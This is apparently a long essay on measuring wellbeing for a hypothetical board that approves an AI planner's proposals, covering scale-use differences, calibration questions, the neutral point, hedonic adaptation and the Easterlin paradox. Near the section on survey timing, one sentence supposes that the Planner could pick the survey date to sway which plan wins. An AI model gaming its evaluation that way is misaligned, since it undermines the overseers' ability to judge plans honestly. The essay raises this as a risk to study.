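Caspar Kaiser, an economist who also worked on the interviews, has used people's memories of their past satisfaction to measure how their rating scales shift. When a woman says today how satisfied she was last year, she presumably uses today's scale. If she rated her life a 6 last year but now remembers it as a 5, she seems to have become stricter in her ratings. Kaiser generally finds that people who become more satisfied also become stricter, so surveys understate how much their lives have improved.

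If surveys understated every improvement by the same proportion, the board could still rank plans correctly. The ranking can be wrong when one plan changes people's scales more than another. Kaiser gives the example of comparing cash transfers with psychotherapy. If cash makes people rate their lives more strictly than therapy does, cash will look less effective than it is.

It's less clear how the scale shifts when satisfaction falls. Kaiser states his finding in terms of people who become more satisfied. If the pattern were symmetrical, people whose lives got worse would become more generous in their ratings, and surveys would understate losses as well as gains. The woman with long COVID fits that pattern, but she is one person. Carolyn Schwartz and her colleagues pooled 19 studies of how patients' standards change with their health. The shifts they found were generally small but went in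 different directions in different studies, which counts against assuming that the pattern is symmetrical.

All of this also depends on people remembering their past satisfaction fairly well. In the early years of a large German survey, people rated their present satisfaction and their satisfaction a year earlier. Their remembered ratings had a correlation of only 0.5 with the ratings they had given at the time. Either forgetting or a change in how people used the scale could explain this.

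### Asking everyone to rate the same thing

Researchers can avoid relying on memory by giving everyone the same thing to rate, usually a vignette, which is a short description of a fictional person's life. If Anna rates the person's satisfaction as 5 and Peter rates it as 7, researchers infer that Peter rates more generously and adjust his rating of his own life accordingly.

Such adjustments can change how countries compare. Americans and Dutch people reported different levels of satisfaction with their incomes, but the difference disappeared when Arie Kapteyn and his colleagues adjusted for scale use. When Viola Angelini and her colleagues adjusted life satisfaction ratings from ten European countries, Denmark dropped from first place to fifth.

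The economist Angus Deaton doubts that people who read the same vignette are rating the same life. A description always leaves things out, and readers may fill the gaps with details from their own lives. Someone whose circumstances are very different from those described may also fail to imagine them properly. Anna and Peter's ratings would then differ because they had different lives in mind, and the adjustment would introduce an error instead of removing one.

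Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, partly avoid Deaton's objection by adding questions that aren't about anyone's life. For example, they ask people how dark a grey circle is on a scale from 0 to 100, how curved a line is, and how large a region is on the map of an invented continent. The right answer to each of these "calibration questions" should be the same for everybody, so differences in the answers show differences in how people use the scale. Their survey had nine of these visual questions and nine vignettes.

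The answers give each person a shifter and a stretcher. The shifter (α) records how far someone's numbers tend to be above or below other people's, and the stretcher (β) records how much of the scale she uses. If the average respondent would give something a score of w, this person gives it

r = 60 + α + β × (w − 60)

plus some error. The 60 is the point around which people's scales diverged in this survey. Take a woman with a shifter of 5 and a stretcher of 0.5. She rates something at 60 + 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 75 when the average respondent would rate it at 80, and at 55 when the average respondent would rate it at 40. Anyone who knew her two numbers could turn her 75 back into an 80. In practice, 18 questions are too few to pin down one person's shifter and stretcher, so Benjamin and colleagues adjust averages and statistical relationships, not individual answers.

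The method needs four assumptions:

1. A straight line translates one person's scale into another's. The answers to the calibration questions fitted this well. But it also requires people to agree on which states are better, and Benjamin and colleagues concede that they may not agree about something as broad as life satisfaction, because they give different weight to different parts of life.
2. Everybody who answers a calibration question is rating the same thing. This is easier to believe of a grey circle than of a vignette, although some screens are brighter than others.
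3. On average, people use the scale for wellbeing questions as they use it for calibration questions.
4. The remaining errors are random, and don't depend on how satisfied people are or on what groups they belong to.

In 2022, Benjamin and colleagues recruited Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 3,358 of them after strict quality checks. These people used the scale very differently. People whose shifter was one standard deviation above average gave answers about 8 points higher out of 100. That is 0.8 points on a 0-to-10 scale, almost as large as the gap between the region's two forecasts. Age, income, education and similar characteristics explained only a small part of these differences.

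The adjustment seems to work, at least for quantities researchers can check. People rated how tall they were from 0 to 100 and also gave their height in feet and inches. A perfect match between the two would give a coefficient of 1. The adjustment raised the coefficient from 0.49 to 0.85 for height, and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight.

For life satisfaction, the adjustment barely changed the usual findings. Married people, religious people and people with higher incomes still reported more satisfaction, by about the same amounts. The results for anxiety changed more, because groups differed more in how they used the middle of the scale than in how they used the part around 70, where the average life satisfaction rating falls. Inequality in wellbeing, measured by the variance of people's answers, fell by more than half. About four-fifths of that reduction came from removing random error, and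 only a fifth from correcting for scale use.

Benjamin and colleagues consider their paper an interim version, according to The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), which collects public evaluations of it. At a workshop in March 2026, Kaiser presented slides titled *Comments on: Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2026). He thought the small changes to the life satisfaction results would be good news for the field if this held more widely. But he asked whether it would hold in other cultures, in poorer countries and in the large traditional surveys, and whether different calibration questions would give the same results. He also asked what happens when a policy changes people's lives, which is the board's question. Researchers who follow people over time usually deal with scale differences by comparing each person only with herself, but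 Kaiser pointed out that this fails if her shifter changes too.

Calibration questions would help the board less than the results on height and weight suggest. The average respondent defines the common scale, so the shifters average zero across the whole sample. If all residents became more generous in their ratings together, the board couldn't detect it by surveying residents alone. It would have to ask people living without the plan the same calibration questions and use one benchmark for both groups.

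Even then, grey circles would reveal only habits that people carry from one kind of question to another. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that such habits account for about three-fifths of the differences in scale use across their calibration questions. A resident who can no longer imagine a much better life may still judge circles as she did before. Vignettes might do better, since the board could ask residents to rate a kind of good life that no longer exists in the region. But those residents would find it very hard to imagine, so Deaton's objection would fully apply.

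### Whether the steps are equal

Even if everyone used the scale in the same way and kept doing so, the board's average would make sense only if the steps between numbers were equal. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that without this assumption, researchers can reverse almost any finding based on such scales.

For example, a survey might offer three answers: "not very satisfied", "fairly satisfied" and "very satisfied". Everyone in group A picks the middle answer, while half of group B picks the lowest and half picks the highest. Which group is more satisfied on average depends on how many points each answer gets.

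| Points for the three answers | Average of group A | Average of group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 3 | 2.5 |

All three ways of scoring keep the answers in the right order, and the answers give no reason to prefer one. Group B is ahead if moving from "fairly" to "very satisfied" is a bigger improvement than moving from "not very" to "fairly satisfied", and group A is ahead if it is a smaller one.

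If one group has at least as many people as the other at or above every possible answer, no scoring that keeps the answers in order can give it a lower average. Groups A and B fail this test, because more of A reaches "fairly satisfied" and more of B reaches "very satisfied". The board could run the test on its forecasts if it had the full distribution of answers, not just the averages. Suppose 83% of residents would answer 10 under the plan and 17% would answer 0, while without it 60% would answer 7 and 40% would answer 8. The average is 8.3 with the plan and 7.4 without it. But if a 7 really stands for 8.5 and an 8 for 9, while 0 and 10 stay the same, the average without the plan becomes 8.7, which is higher than the plan's 8.3.

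The more unequal the steps between numbers on people's scales are, the more worried the board should be. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) asked British and American respondents to rate their lives from 0 to 10, then to move sliders for the numbers along a line until the gaps matched what they had meant by each number. The sliders started in random positions so that they wouldn't suggest an answer. Kaiser and Lepinteur then scored each person's steps from 0 (perfectly equal) to 1 (a single step covers the whole range).

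The average score was 0.174, so people's steps were unequal but not wildly so. Other methods mostly gave slightly lower figures. On the same measure, scoring three answers as 1, 2 and 4 comes out at 0.33, about twice as uneven as the average respondent's scale. (Groups A and B started level, though, so even a slight unevenness would have separated them.)

Kaiser and Lepinteur also reran the analyses in 73 published papers on wellbeing. If any scoring that keeps the answers in order is allowed, about 60% of the results can change direction. If the steps between answers can be uneven only to a plausible degree, about 25% can. Precise estimates were much less likely to change direction than imprecise ones. This is a good reply to Bond and Lang's most sweeping claim, though a quarter is still a large share.

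Comparisons of size were less robust. Even among plausible scales, estimates of how much income would make up for being unemployed varied widely. The approval rule in its simplest form depends only on which plan has the higher average, which is the more robust kind of result. A board that wanted to weigh a gain in satisfaction against its cost would also need to estimate the size of the gain, and such estimates are far less reliable.

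Some people also use only a few prominent numbers on the scale, and Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that education predicts who does this. Allowing for it helps explain why education seems to add so little to life satisfaction once researchers account for income. A plan that changed people's level of education could therefore change average reported life satisfaction partly by changing how many people round their answers.

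### The case for taking the numbers at face value

The philosopher Michael Plant thinks these worries are mostly overdone. He assumes that a person answering a survey wants the researchers to understand her. Nobody has told her what a 7 means, so she picks the meaning she expects others to pick. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a solution a focal point. For example, if two friends agree to meet in a city but forget to say where, each will go to the most obvious place, and they will often find each other. Treating the numbers on a scale as equally spaced is an obvious way to read them, so people may use much the same scale without discussing it.

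In *A Happy Probability* (2024), Plant reviews the evidence on whether people's scales have equal steps and mean the same thing to different people. He concludes that any departures are small and would change few practical conclusions, if any. He recommends treating the numbers as comparable for now and correcting them statistically if better evidence shows that they aren't. However, the forum post *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation* criticises the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation where Plant works, for rating charities on life satisfaction scores without adjusting for changes in scale.

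Plant's position looks reasonable for comparisons between people alive today. The grey circles and the sliders both show real differences in how people use scales, but these differences rarely overturn the main findings about who is satisfied. His argument gives much less support to the region's forecast, because a focal point depends on what people expect others to think, and those expectations depend on a shared background. People who had grown up with AI companions might settle on a common meaning for 8 that differs from the one the board had in mind when it read the forecast.

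### Where a good life starts on the scale

In the version of the approval rule with a set level, the board has to choose that level. Knowing the neutral point would help, which is the place on the scale where being alive is neither better nor worse for someone than not existing. A board that sets the level at 4 may be accepting lives that are well worth living or lives that are worse than not existing, depending on where the neutral point is.

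Many people around the world rate their lives below 5, the middle of the scale and the obvious guess for the neutral point. Dupret and Plant (2026) point out in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* that if 5 were neutral, saving these people from death would count as making things worse. If 0 were neutral, even a life of constant agony couldn't count as bad, because nobody can answer below 0.

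In the Happier Lives Institute's *Comparability linearity and neutrality pilot report*, a small survey of UK residents, respondents said on average that someone at 5.3 out of 10 would be neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. They put the point at which they would be indifferent between being alive and being dead much lower, at 1.3, though that figure comes from only 79 people.

Other surveys haven't narrowed the range. The estimates that Dupret and Plant collected run from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. The lowest came from 70 people in Ghana and Kenya, who said where on the ladder life becomes worse than dying. The highest came from asking what level would be minimally acceptable for living an extra year. The wording seems to matter a great deal, and the right wording isn't obvious.

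The neutral point, above which a life is worth continuing, may also depend on what makes a life good. If wellbeing is happiness, a life is worth continuing when it contains more happiness than unhappiness, whatever the person thinks of it. If wellbeing is satisfaction with one's life, Dupret and Plant suggest that people may be entitled to decide for themselves where the neutral point is. The two views could be compatible if people think that someone who rates her life 2 would still be about as happy as she is unhappy.

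A board can ignore the neutral point if it only compares averages for the same people, since moving the point doesn't change which average is higher. But the neutral point matters when plans change how many people there are or how long they live. Dupret and Plant give the example of saving someone who would live another 30 years with a life satisfaction of 7 out of 10. This is worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 5, and 150 if it is 2.

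The choice of neutral point can change which of two plans scores higher. Suppose one plan leaves the region with a million people at 8 and another leaves it with two million at 6, and the board adds up how far each person is above the neutral point. With a neutral point of 1.3, the plan with more people scores higher, by 9.4 million points a year to 6.7 million. With a neutral point of 5.3, the plan with fewer people does, by 2.7 million to 1.4 million.

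The neutral point gives at most a minimum for a set level. A plan under which everyone answered 3 would be well above the pilot's 1.3, but most people would hesitate to call a region full of dissatisfied people a good future. The board has to choose how far above the minimum to set the level, and a level that seems demanding at first may become easier to meet. If the board chooses 6 when the best life residents can imagine is worth 10, meeting the level requires a satisfaction of 6. If the plan then narrows the best life they can imagine to 8, residents will answer 6 when their satisfaction is only 4.8.

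## How satisfaction adapts after lives change

Even people who keep using the scale in the same way may give the same answer before and after a major change, because their satisfaction has returned to its old level. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation. In 1971, Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed that people live on a "hedonic treadmill", on which better circumstances bring no lasting gain in happiness. If that were true of most changes, satisfaction wouldn't track how lives go in the way the approval rule requires.

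### Lottery winners and accident victims

In 1978, Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents with people who had experienced neither. Many writers have cited the study as showing that the winners were no happier than other people and that the paralysed people were no less happy.

*Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) points out that the study showed neither. The paralysed people gave lower ratings than the comparison group, and the difference was statistically significant. The winners gave higher ratings, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A study of only 22 winners could easily miss a real difference. With a comparison group of about the same size, the winners would have had to be about 0.6 standard deviations happier for the difference to be significant. If the standard deviation is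 two points on a 0-to-10 scale, that is 1.2 points, more than the gap between the region's two forecasts.

The researchers also had no ratings from before the wins and accidents. Clark, Diener and colleagues note in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* that people with paraplegia may have been happier than average before their injuries, perhaps because outgoing people do more of the things that cause spinal injuries. If so, comparing them with other people would understate how much happiness they had lost.

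### Following the same people for years

Panel surveys avoid this problem by interviewing the same people every year. Some of them will marry, lose a job or lose a spouse between interviews, so researchers can compare each person's answers before and after. Clark and colleagues did this with twenty years of a German survey (1984 to 2003) that asks about life satisfaction from 0 to 10. In simplified form, their model is

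satisfaction = a + θ_k + the effects of income, health, age and so on

Here, a is the person's usual level, and θ_k is the effect of an event that happened k years ago. θ_k is about the same for every k if people don't adapt at all, and falls to zero in the later years if they adapt fully.

The table gives some of the estimates in points, with men first and women second.

| Event | First year | Third year | Five years or more |
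|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, while it lasts | −0.76 / −0.53 | −0.59 / −0.34 | −0.52 / −0.15 |
| Death of a spouse | −1.02 / −1.02 | −0.27 / 0.00 | +0.31 / +0.32 |
| Divorce | −0.07 / −0.05 | +0.21 / −0.05 | +0.56 / +0.30 |
| Layoff | −0.25 / −0.14 | +0.01 / +0.08 | +0.06 / 0.00 |
| Marriage, while it lasts | +0.31 / +0.39 | +0.02 / −0.01 | −0.08 / −0.16 |
| Birth of a child | +0.06 / +0.18 | −0.16 / −0.20 | −0.06 / −0.05 |

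Clark and colleagues conclude that people adapt fully to every event they studied except unemployment. Men who stay unemployed hardly adapt. Women may adapt after about four years, but that estimate is based on very few women.

The unemployment figures compare being unemployed with being outside the labour force. Men with jobs score 0.23 points higher than men outside the labour force, so an unemployed man is almost a full point less satisfied than he would be in work. The layoff figures cover only the dismissal itself, not the effects of lost income or being out of work. The figures for widows and widowers use people who have never married as the baseline. Married people score about 0.19 points above that baseline, so a woman in her third year of widowhood is probably still a little less satisfied than she was when married, though by five years the gap has closed.

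Divorce seems to do little harm because most of the drop in satisfaction comes before it. Men's satisfaction is already down by 0.49 points in the year before they divorce. The board could make a similar mistake if it used residents' satisfaction just before the plan began as its baseline. Residents who dreaded the plan might already be less satisfied by then, which would make the plan look less harmful than it was.

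Estimates of how fully people adapt also depend on the method. In an earlier version of the paper, Clark and colleagues (2006) had concluded that people adapt only partly to marriage. The psychologist Richard Lucas, a co-author, had found only partial adaptation to divorce using a different analysis of the same German survey. Lucas summed up this research by saying that "adaptation is not inevitable", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick*.

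Average satisfaction can return to its old level even if many people's satisfaction doesn't. In *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, Lucas, Clark and colleagues used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 people to study how satisfaction changes after people marry and after a marriage ends. On average, people moved back toward their earlier satisfaction, but individuals differed substantially. If an event permanently raises satisfaction by half a point for half of people and lowers it by the same amount for the rest, the average will look as if everyone had fully adapted, and the approval rule would treat the event as having had no effect.

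The largest pooled analysis, *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012), combines 188 publications covering 65,911 people and looks at four family events and four work events. It found that the effects differed between events and didn't depend on how desirable people suppose the events to be. The board therefore can't assume that something everybody wants will raise the score for long.

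Luhmann and Eid (2009), in *Does it Really Feel the Same?*, found that people's life satisfaction generally fell further with repeated spells of unemployment. If the region's machines took over work in waves, and people retrained and lost their jobs again each time, the drop in satisfaction after the first wave could be a poor guide to the drops after later ones.

### How far people recover from disability

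Oswald and Powdthavee used a British panel survey that asks people to rate their life satisfaction from 1 to 7. They studied people too disabled to work, and called them severely disabled if they also couldn't manage at least one everyday task, such as climbing stairs or dressing. They followed 61 people from two years before they became disabled to two years after. Their average satisfaction was about 4.8 beforehand, fell to 3.7 in the year they became disabled, and rose to 4.1 two years later. In a much smaller group disabled by accidents, average satisfaction fell by nearly two points, then recovered slightly more than half of that.

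The main estimates compare each person's satisfaction at different times and account for income and other circumstances. Moderate disability lowered satisfaction by 0.41 points at first and by about 0.20 points after three years, so people recovered about half of the loss. Severe disability lowered it by 0.60 points at first and by about 0.41 later, so people recovered roughly a third.

Lucas used the same British and German surveys and concluded that people essentially don't adapt to disability. Differences in statistical method seem to explain much of the disagreement. Oswald and Powdthavee's evidence of adaptation disappeared when they used a method that also draws on differences between people. Comparing each person's answers only with their own answers in other years seems better, because people who become disabled tend to be less satisfied than average beforehand. But the estimates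 from that method depend on who is included. When Oswald and Powdthavee kept only people who had answered in every year, the estimated recovery from severe disability rose to more than 60%, and they couldn't rule out a full recovery from moderate disability.

Some of this recovery may not be adaptation. A blind person who learns Braille can do more than she could before, and she may be more satisfied for that reason. Other people have illnesses that keep getting worse, which would hide any adaptation.

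### Why the effects might fade

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert explain adaptation through attention. People notice an event, react to it, find an explanation for it, and then think about it less. On this view, a new house stops making its owner happy once it no longer surprises her, and a loss hurts less once the person has made sense of it. An AI companion that is very good at explaining things might make both the happiness and the pain fade faster.

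People's goals can also change. A man who can no longer play football may come to care more about chess, and then his injury frustrates fewer of his wishes. Changing goals takes time, and some people never manage it.

People also judge their lives partly against what they are used to, so a higher standard of living gradually comes to seem normal. But the economist Richard Easterlin found that people's hopes for marriage and children don't adjust fully to what they have, so he expects people to adapt only partly in those areas of life.

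None of these explanations makes it obvious why people adapt to the death of a spouse but not to unemployment. Perhaps seeing the neighbours leave for work every morning reminds unemployed people of what they've lost. If that's the reason, the German results might be too pessimistic for the region, where nearly everybody would stop working. But if people suffer because they have nothing useful to do, the results might apply there too, and to far more people.

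### Whether feelings recover too

A recovery in reported life satisfaction doesn't prove that people feel better. As Fabian (2019) argues in *Adaptation or Scale-Norming?*, they may be using the scale differently. Asking people how they feel at particular moments gives better evidence. In 2005, Jason Riis and his colleagues did this with haemodialysis patients, who depend on a machine to clean their blood. They found little evidence that the patients were in worse moods than healthy people, and suggested that the patients had adapted.

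A change in the patients' view of what counts as a good life can't explain this result by itself, because the questions were about their current mood. But like Brickman's team, Riis and his colleagues compared patients with other people, not with their own past. Failing to find a difference is also weaker evidence than showing that there isn't one.

Oswald and Powdthavee found a similar recovery when they replaced life satisfaction with a questionnaire on psychological distress, which supports the view that some of the adaptation is real. They also argue that disabled people can't simply be rescaling their answers, because their ratings stay lower for years. That argument is less convincing, because people who only partly rescaled their answers would show the same pattern.

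Feelings may recover more fully than judgements do. Buecker (2023), citing the pooled analysis of life events, notes that major events tend to affect people's evaluations of their lives for longer than they affect their feelings. Good moods among dialysis patients therefore don't show that they are as satisfied with their lives as they used to be. A board using the U-index could also stop detecting a lasting harm sooner than a board using life satisfaction.

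### People with locked-in syndrome

Many people with severe, lasting disabilities report a good quality of life, which researchers call the disability paradox. Locked-in syndrome is an extreme case. It usually follows a brainstem stroke and leaves a person conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. Many patients communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down, and some later regain some speech or movement.

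For *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association and asked them to rate their wellbeing on a scale from −5, the worst period they had ever had, to +5, the best period of their life before the syndrome. This scale makes patients less likely to rate themselves only against other patients, but those who remember the past as better than it was will rate the present too low.

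Of the 65 patients with usable answers, 47 (72%) rated their lives at 0 or above, which the researchers counted as happy. The median rating in this group was +3, so many of them placed life with near-total paralysis much closer to their best years than to their worst. The other 18 patients had a median of −4.

However, these 65 people are only 39% of those invited. Another 77 didn't reply, and 26 skipped questions the researchers needed. The share of happy patients among everyone invited could be anywhere from 28%, if all 103 of these patients were unhappy, to 89%, if all of them were happy. The true figure is probably below 72%, since the patients with the worst lives may have been the least likely to reply, and those who skipped questions had more pain than the others. Members of an association may also be in a more stable condition and less isolated than other patients.

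Patients needed a helper to record their answers. The helper was often someone whose care they depended on, so they may not have wanted to seem ungrateful. The researchers told helpers not to influence the answers, but couldn't check whether they did. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, about half of 51 patients reported pain, and most of those said they hadn't told the clinical staff about it.

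Patients who had lived with the syndrome for longer were happier, as one would expect if people adapt. But unhappy patients may die sooner, because they have more complications or doctors treat them less vigorously. Happy patients would then make up a larger share of the long-term survivors even if nobody had become happier.

Surveying the same people twice avoids part of this problem. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, surveyed 39 patients in 2007 and again in 2013. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75% reported a stable or better quality of life, and their level of disability in 2007 didn't predict their quality of life in 2013. These patients had all survived for six years, so the study can't show how the others would have fared. It does suggest that the happiness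 patients reported in Bruno's survey wasn't just a short-lived mood.

Patients who said they were happy also didn't always want their lives prolonged. Only half wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, compared with 14% of the unhappy patients. Bruno and colleagues admit that this makes the happy answers harder to interpret. A patient might be content with her life and still willing for it to end, or her rating might have left out something she considered when asked about resuscitation.

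### What healthy people expect

*Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, a research review by Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), reports that patients' quality of life is better than even their caregivers and relatives assume. Most healthy people would probably not guess that any of these patients were happy.

When people predict their own future feelings, which psychologists call affective forecasting, they tend to overestimate how long their reactions will last. In a 1998 study by Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues, university lecturers expected that being refused a permanent post would make them unhappy for years, but lecturers who had been refused one were happier than the first group had predicted. Gilbert's team called this error durability bias and blamed it partly on "immune neglect", in which people overlook how good they are at explaining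 away bad news and making the best of it. Healthy people in the dialysis study likewise underestimated how well they would adapt to being patients.

These findings support the earlier doubt about trusting the board's own horror at the plan. But a healthy person who says that she would hate to be paralysed may be wrong about her mood in five years and still be right that she would lose most of what she now cares about. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* makes the related point that relatives who decide for a patient may know exactly what she used to value and still misjudge how she would rate her life now, because her standards may have changed since the injury.

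### How the survey date can decide

Adaptation can lead the board to overlook both harms and benefits. When a plan permanently takes something from people, the loss may disappear from the score once they get used to it. The same may happen to the gain when a plan gives people something they keep and use every day. A plan that harmed people and one that helped them could then have equal scores.

Suppose the board has three plans to choose from, and residents would average 7.4 without any of them.

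- The homes plan gives every household a larger and quieter home. Residents are delighted at first, but soon take their homes for granted.
- The jobs plan finds work for the 30% of residents who would otherwise be unemployed. If each of them gains a full point and doesn't adapt, the average rises by 0.3.
- The relocation plan moves everyone to new towns and separates most people from their old friends. This costs 1.2 points in the first year, 0.4 in the third and nothing by the tenth, although people still rarely see those friends. Better clinics in the new towns add 0.4 throughout.

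| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Homes plan | **8.2** | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| Jobs plan | 7.7 | **7.7** | **7.7** |
| Relocation plan | 6.6 | 7.4 | **7.8** |

The homes plan wins if the board goes by reported satisfaction in year one, the jobs plan if it goes by year three, and the relocation plan if it goes by year ten. Even if the residents answered honestly and the forecasts were exact, the board's choice of date would determine which plan won. If the Planner could suggest the date, it could influence that outcome.

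The exact timing of a survey matters most soon after a change. *Zooming in on Life Events* (2012) tracked people's life satisfaction around events, comparing dates accurate to within twelve months with dates accurate to within three. The more precise dates gave a clearer picture of adaptation, especially after bad events. A survey described as "one year after the move" could therefore give quite different results depending on whether residents had moved nine or fifteen months earlier.

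The board could avoid relying on one date by adding up the scores over time, as WELLBY calculations do. If satisfaction changes steadily between the dates in the table, the jobs plan is clearly the best from year one to year ten, at about 2.7 point-years per resident, compared with 1.25 for the homes plan and 0.6 for the relocation plan. If the scores then stay at their year-ten levels until year thirty, the totals are 8.7 for jobs, 8.6 for relocation and 1.25 for homes, and the relocation plan overtakes the jobs plan about a year later.

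Adding up the scores counts the unhappiness of the first few years, which a survey in year ten would miss. But it still gives no weight to the lost friendships after people stop minding, or to the better homes after people stop noticing them. The board would also have to choose how far ahead to count, and in this example that choice determines which of two very different plans is selected.

### Counting adaptation as a benefit

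Someone who supports the approval rule could reply that these aren't errors. If people separated from their friends have become as satisfied as they were before, the move now harms them less, and the score correctly reflects that. Some researchers similarly argue that we should take disabled people's ratings at face value, and that there is no paradox to explain. It would be strange, and rather insulting, for the board to tell a happy patient with locked-in syndrome that her life must be going badly.

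Much of this reply is right. Suffering that ends is better than suffering that continues, and a board that ignored adaptation would overestimate how much misery many plans would cause. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* goes further and argues that a patient whose moment-to-moment experiences are broadly positive may have an acceptable quality of life even if she isn't satisfied with her life overall.

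But the reply has to apply to gains as well. If the relocation plan does no harm once people stop minding, then the homes plan does no good once people stop noticing, even if they sleep better every night. Someone who holds that only satisfaction matters could accept both conclusions, but anyone who accepts only the first has to explain why getting used to a change shrinks losses and not gains.

Courts face a similar choice when they compensate injured people. In Oswald and Powdthavee's model, a judge who wants to restore an injured person's earlier level of happiness should award less for later years, because the person will have partly adapted by then. But if the award is meant to make up for a lost ability, such as walking, the person's recovery in mood is no reason to reduce it.

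A happy patient with locked-in syndrome would presumably still accept a cure if one existed. She can be satisfied with her life and also know that she has lost something, so counting the loss doesn't disrespect her. This doesn't settle whether people who have adapted to bad conditions are living well, but the board could at least ask residents what they have lost that they would want back.

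## The Easterlin paradox of rising incomes and flat satisfaction

If people get used to most changes in their lives, they may also get used to being richer. A country's economy could then grow for decades without its people reporting more satisfaction. Richard Easterlin found signs of this in 1974, and economists have argued about it ever since. The argument matters to the board because an AI system that can do most of the work may well propose a plan that makes everyone much richer. If reported satisfaction stayed flat, the approval rule would not count the added wealth in the plan's favor.

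### Two claims about income

The Easterlin paradox is an apparent conflict between two claims. The first is that at any one date, richer people report more satisfaction than poorer people, and people in richer countries report more than people in poorer ones. The second is that over the long run, satisfaction rises no faster in countries whose incomes grow faster. If a higher income makes one person more satisfied than another, we would expect higher incomes for everybody to raise the average.

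Easterlin's long-run evidence in 1974 came only from the United States, where surveys since 1946 had asked people how happy they were. Reported happiness rose for some years and then fell back. Easterlin saw "a noticeable swing, but little indication of any net trend up or down", although Americans had become much richer. According to O'Connor's *Richard A. Easterlin* (2026), the economist Moses Abramovitz named the paradox in 1979.

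Easterlin's defenders claim that economic growth doesn't predict which countries' satisfaction will rise, not that a country's satisfaction never changes. Critics complain that this is a retreat. In *Economic Growth and Happiness in Nations Between 1946-2019*, Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven describe the paradox as originally the claim that income adds nothing to a nation's happiness, and now only the claim that growth adds nothing to it in the long run.

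### What doubling an income predicts

An extra $10,000 a year changes a poor person's life far more than a rich person's. Researchers therefore usually relate satisfaction to the logarithm of income, which rises by the same amount whenever income rises by the same percentage:

satisfaction = a + b × ln(income)

*The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) estimates that b is about 0.4, other things being equal, based on answers to the 0-to-10 ladder question from more than 1.5 million people in 158 countries between 2009 and 2019. Since ln(2) is about 0.69, the formula predicts that doubling someone's income raises their answer by about 0.4 × 0.69 = 0.28 points.

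The predicted gain is the same whether income rises from $10,000 to $20,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000. An extra $10,000 predicts a gain of 0.28 points for someone whose income is $10,000, but less than 0.04 points for someone whose income is $100,000. On a graph with income in dollars, the line climbs steeply and then looks almost flat, which can give the false impression that money stops mattering above some threshold. In Oparina and colleagues' data, most people in the richest quarter report more satisfaction than the formula predicts.

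### The challenge from Stevenson and Wolfers

Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, questioned the paradox using many surveys from several decades. They found that people in richer countries report more satisfaction, with no income level beyond which more income stops making a difference. The link between income and satisfaction was about as strong across countries as among people in the same country. They also found that happiness had tended to rise as countries' economies grew.

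Stevenson and Wolfers concluded that absolute income clearly matters to satisfaction, and that how it compares with other people's income matters less. If people cared only about being richer than their neighbours, people in rich countries would be no more satisfied than people in poor ones.

Easterlin and O'Connor (2020) reply in *The Easterlin Paradox* that something other than income could explain why richer countries are more satisfied. The countries that industrialised first were also early to adopt policies such as social insurance, and they didn't need to be rich to do so. Germany introduced social insurance in the 1880s, when its annual output was less than $4,000 per person in 2011 dollars. Costa Rica adopted similar policies in the 1940s, when its output was about $3,000 per person.

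Costa Rica now ranks fourth in the world for life evaluation, with an average of 7.4 (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, *International evidence on happiness and social media*, in the World Happiness Report 2026). This fits Easterlin and O'Connor's explanation, but Costa Rica is only one country. Latin American countries generally score about half a point higher than their incomes and social conditions predict, perhaps because of their family life.

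### How long the long run has to be

Satisfaction usually falls in a recession and recovers with the economy. A survey series that begins in a slump and ends in a boom will show income and satisfaction rising together, even if neither has a lasting effect on satisfaction. Easterlin and O'Connor think Stevenson and Wolfers mistook this short-term pattern for a long-term one. In a 2012 update with Daniel Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers left out the latest available round of one international survey and cut European series, some of them 30 years or longer, into ten-year pieces.

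For their own test, Easterlin and O'Connor estimated how fast satisfaction and income had changed in each country, then checked whether satisfaction had risen more where income had grown faster. They did this for 54 countries with an average of 28 years of data and for 96 countries with an average of 14 years. Neither group showed a statistically significant relationship.

The sample of 54 countries excludes 13 that had moved from communism to capitalism. Incomes there collapsed, mostly in the 1990s, and then slowly recovered, but the surveys began too late to record much of the collapse. If Easterlin and O'Connor include these countries, the relationship becomes positive and significant. There is a good reason for the exclusion, since satisfaction had probably fallen before the surveys began. In Hungary, where surveys started earlier, satisfaction fell substantially.

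Still, the result depends heavily on such choices. In the larger group, the relationship becomes significant if the minimum series length is ten years instead of twelve, even without the former communist countries. Easterlin and O'Connor say that the shorter series mostly pick up booms and slumps. That can't fully explain the considerable correlation between growth and happiness that Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven found in 48 countries, because they used only series of at least 20 years.

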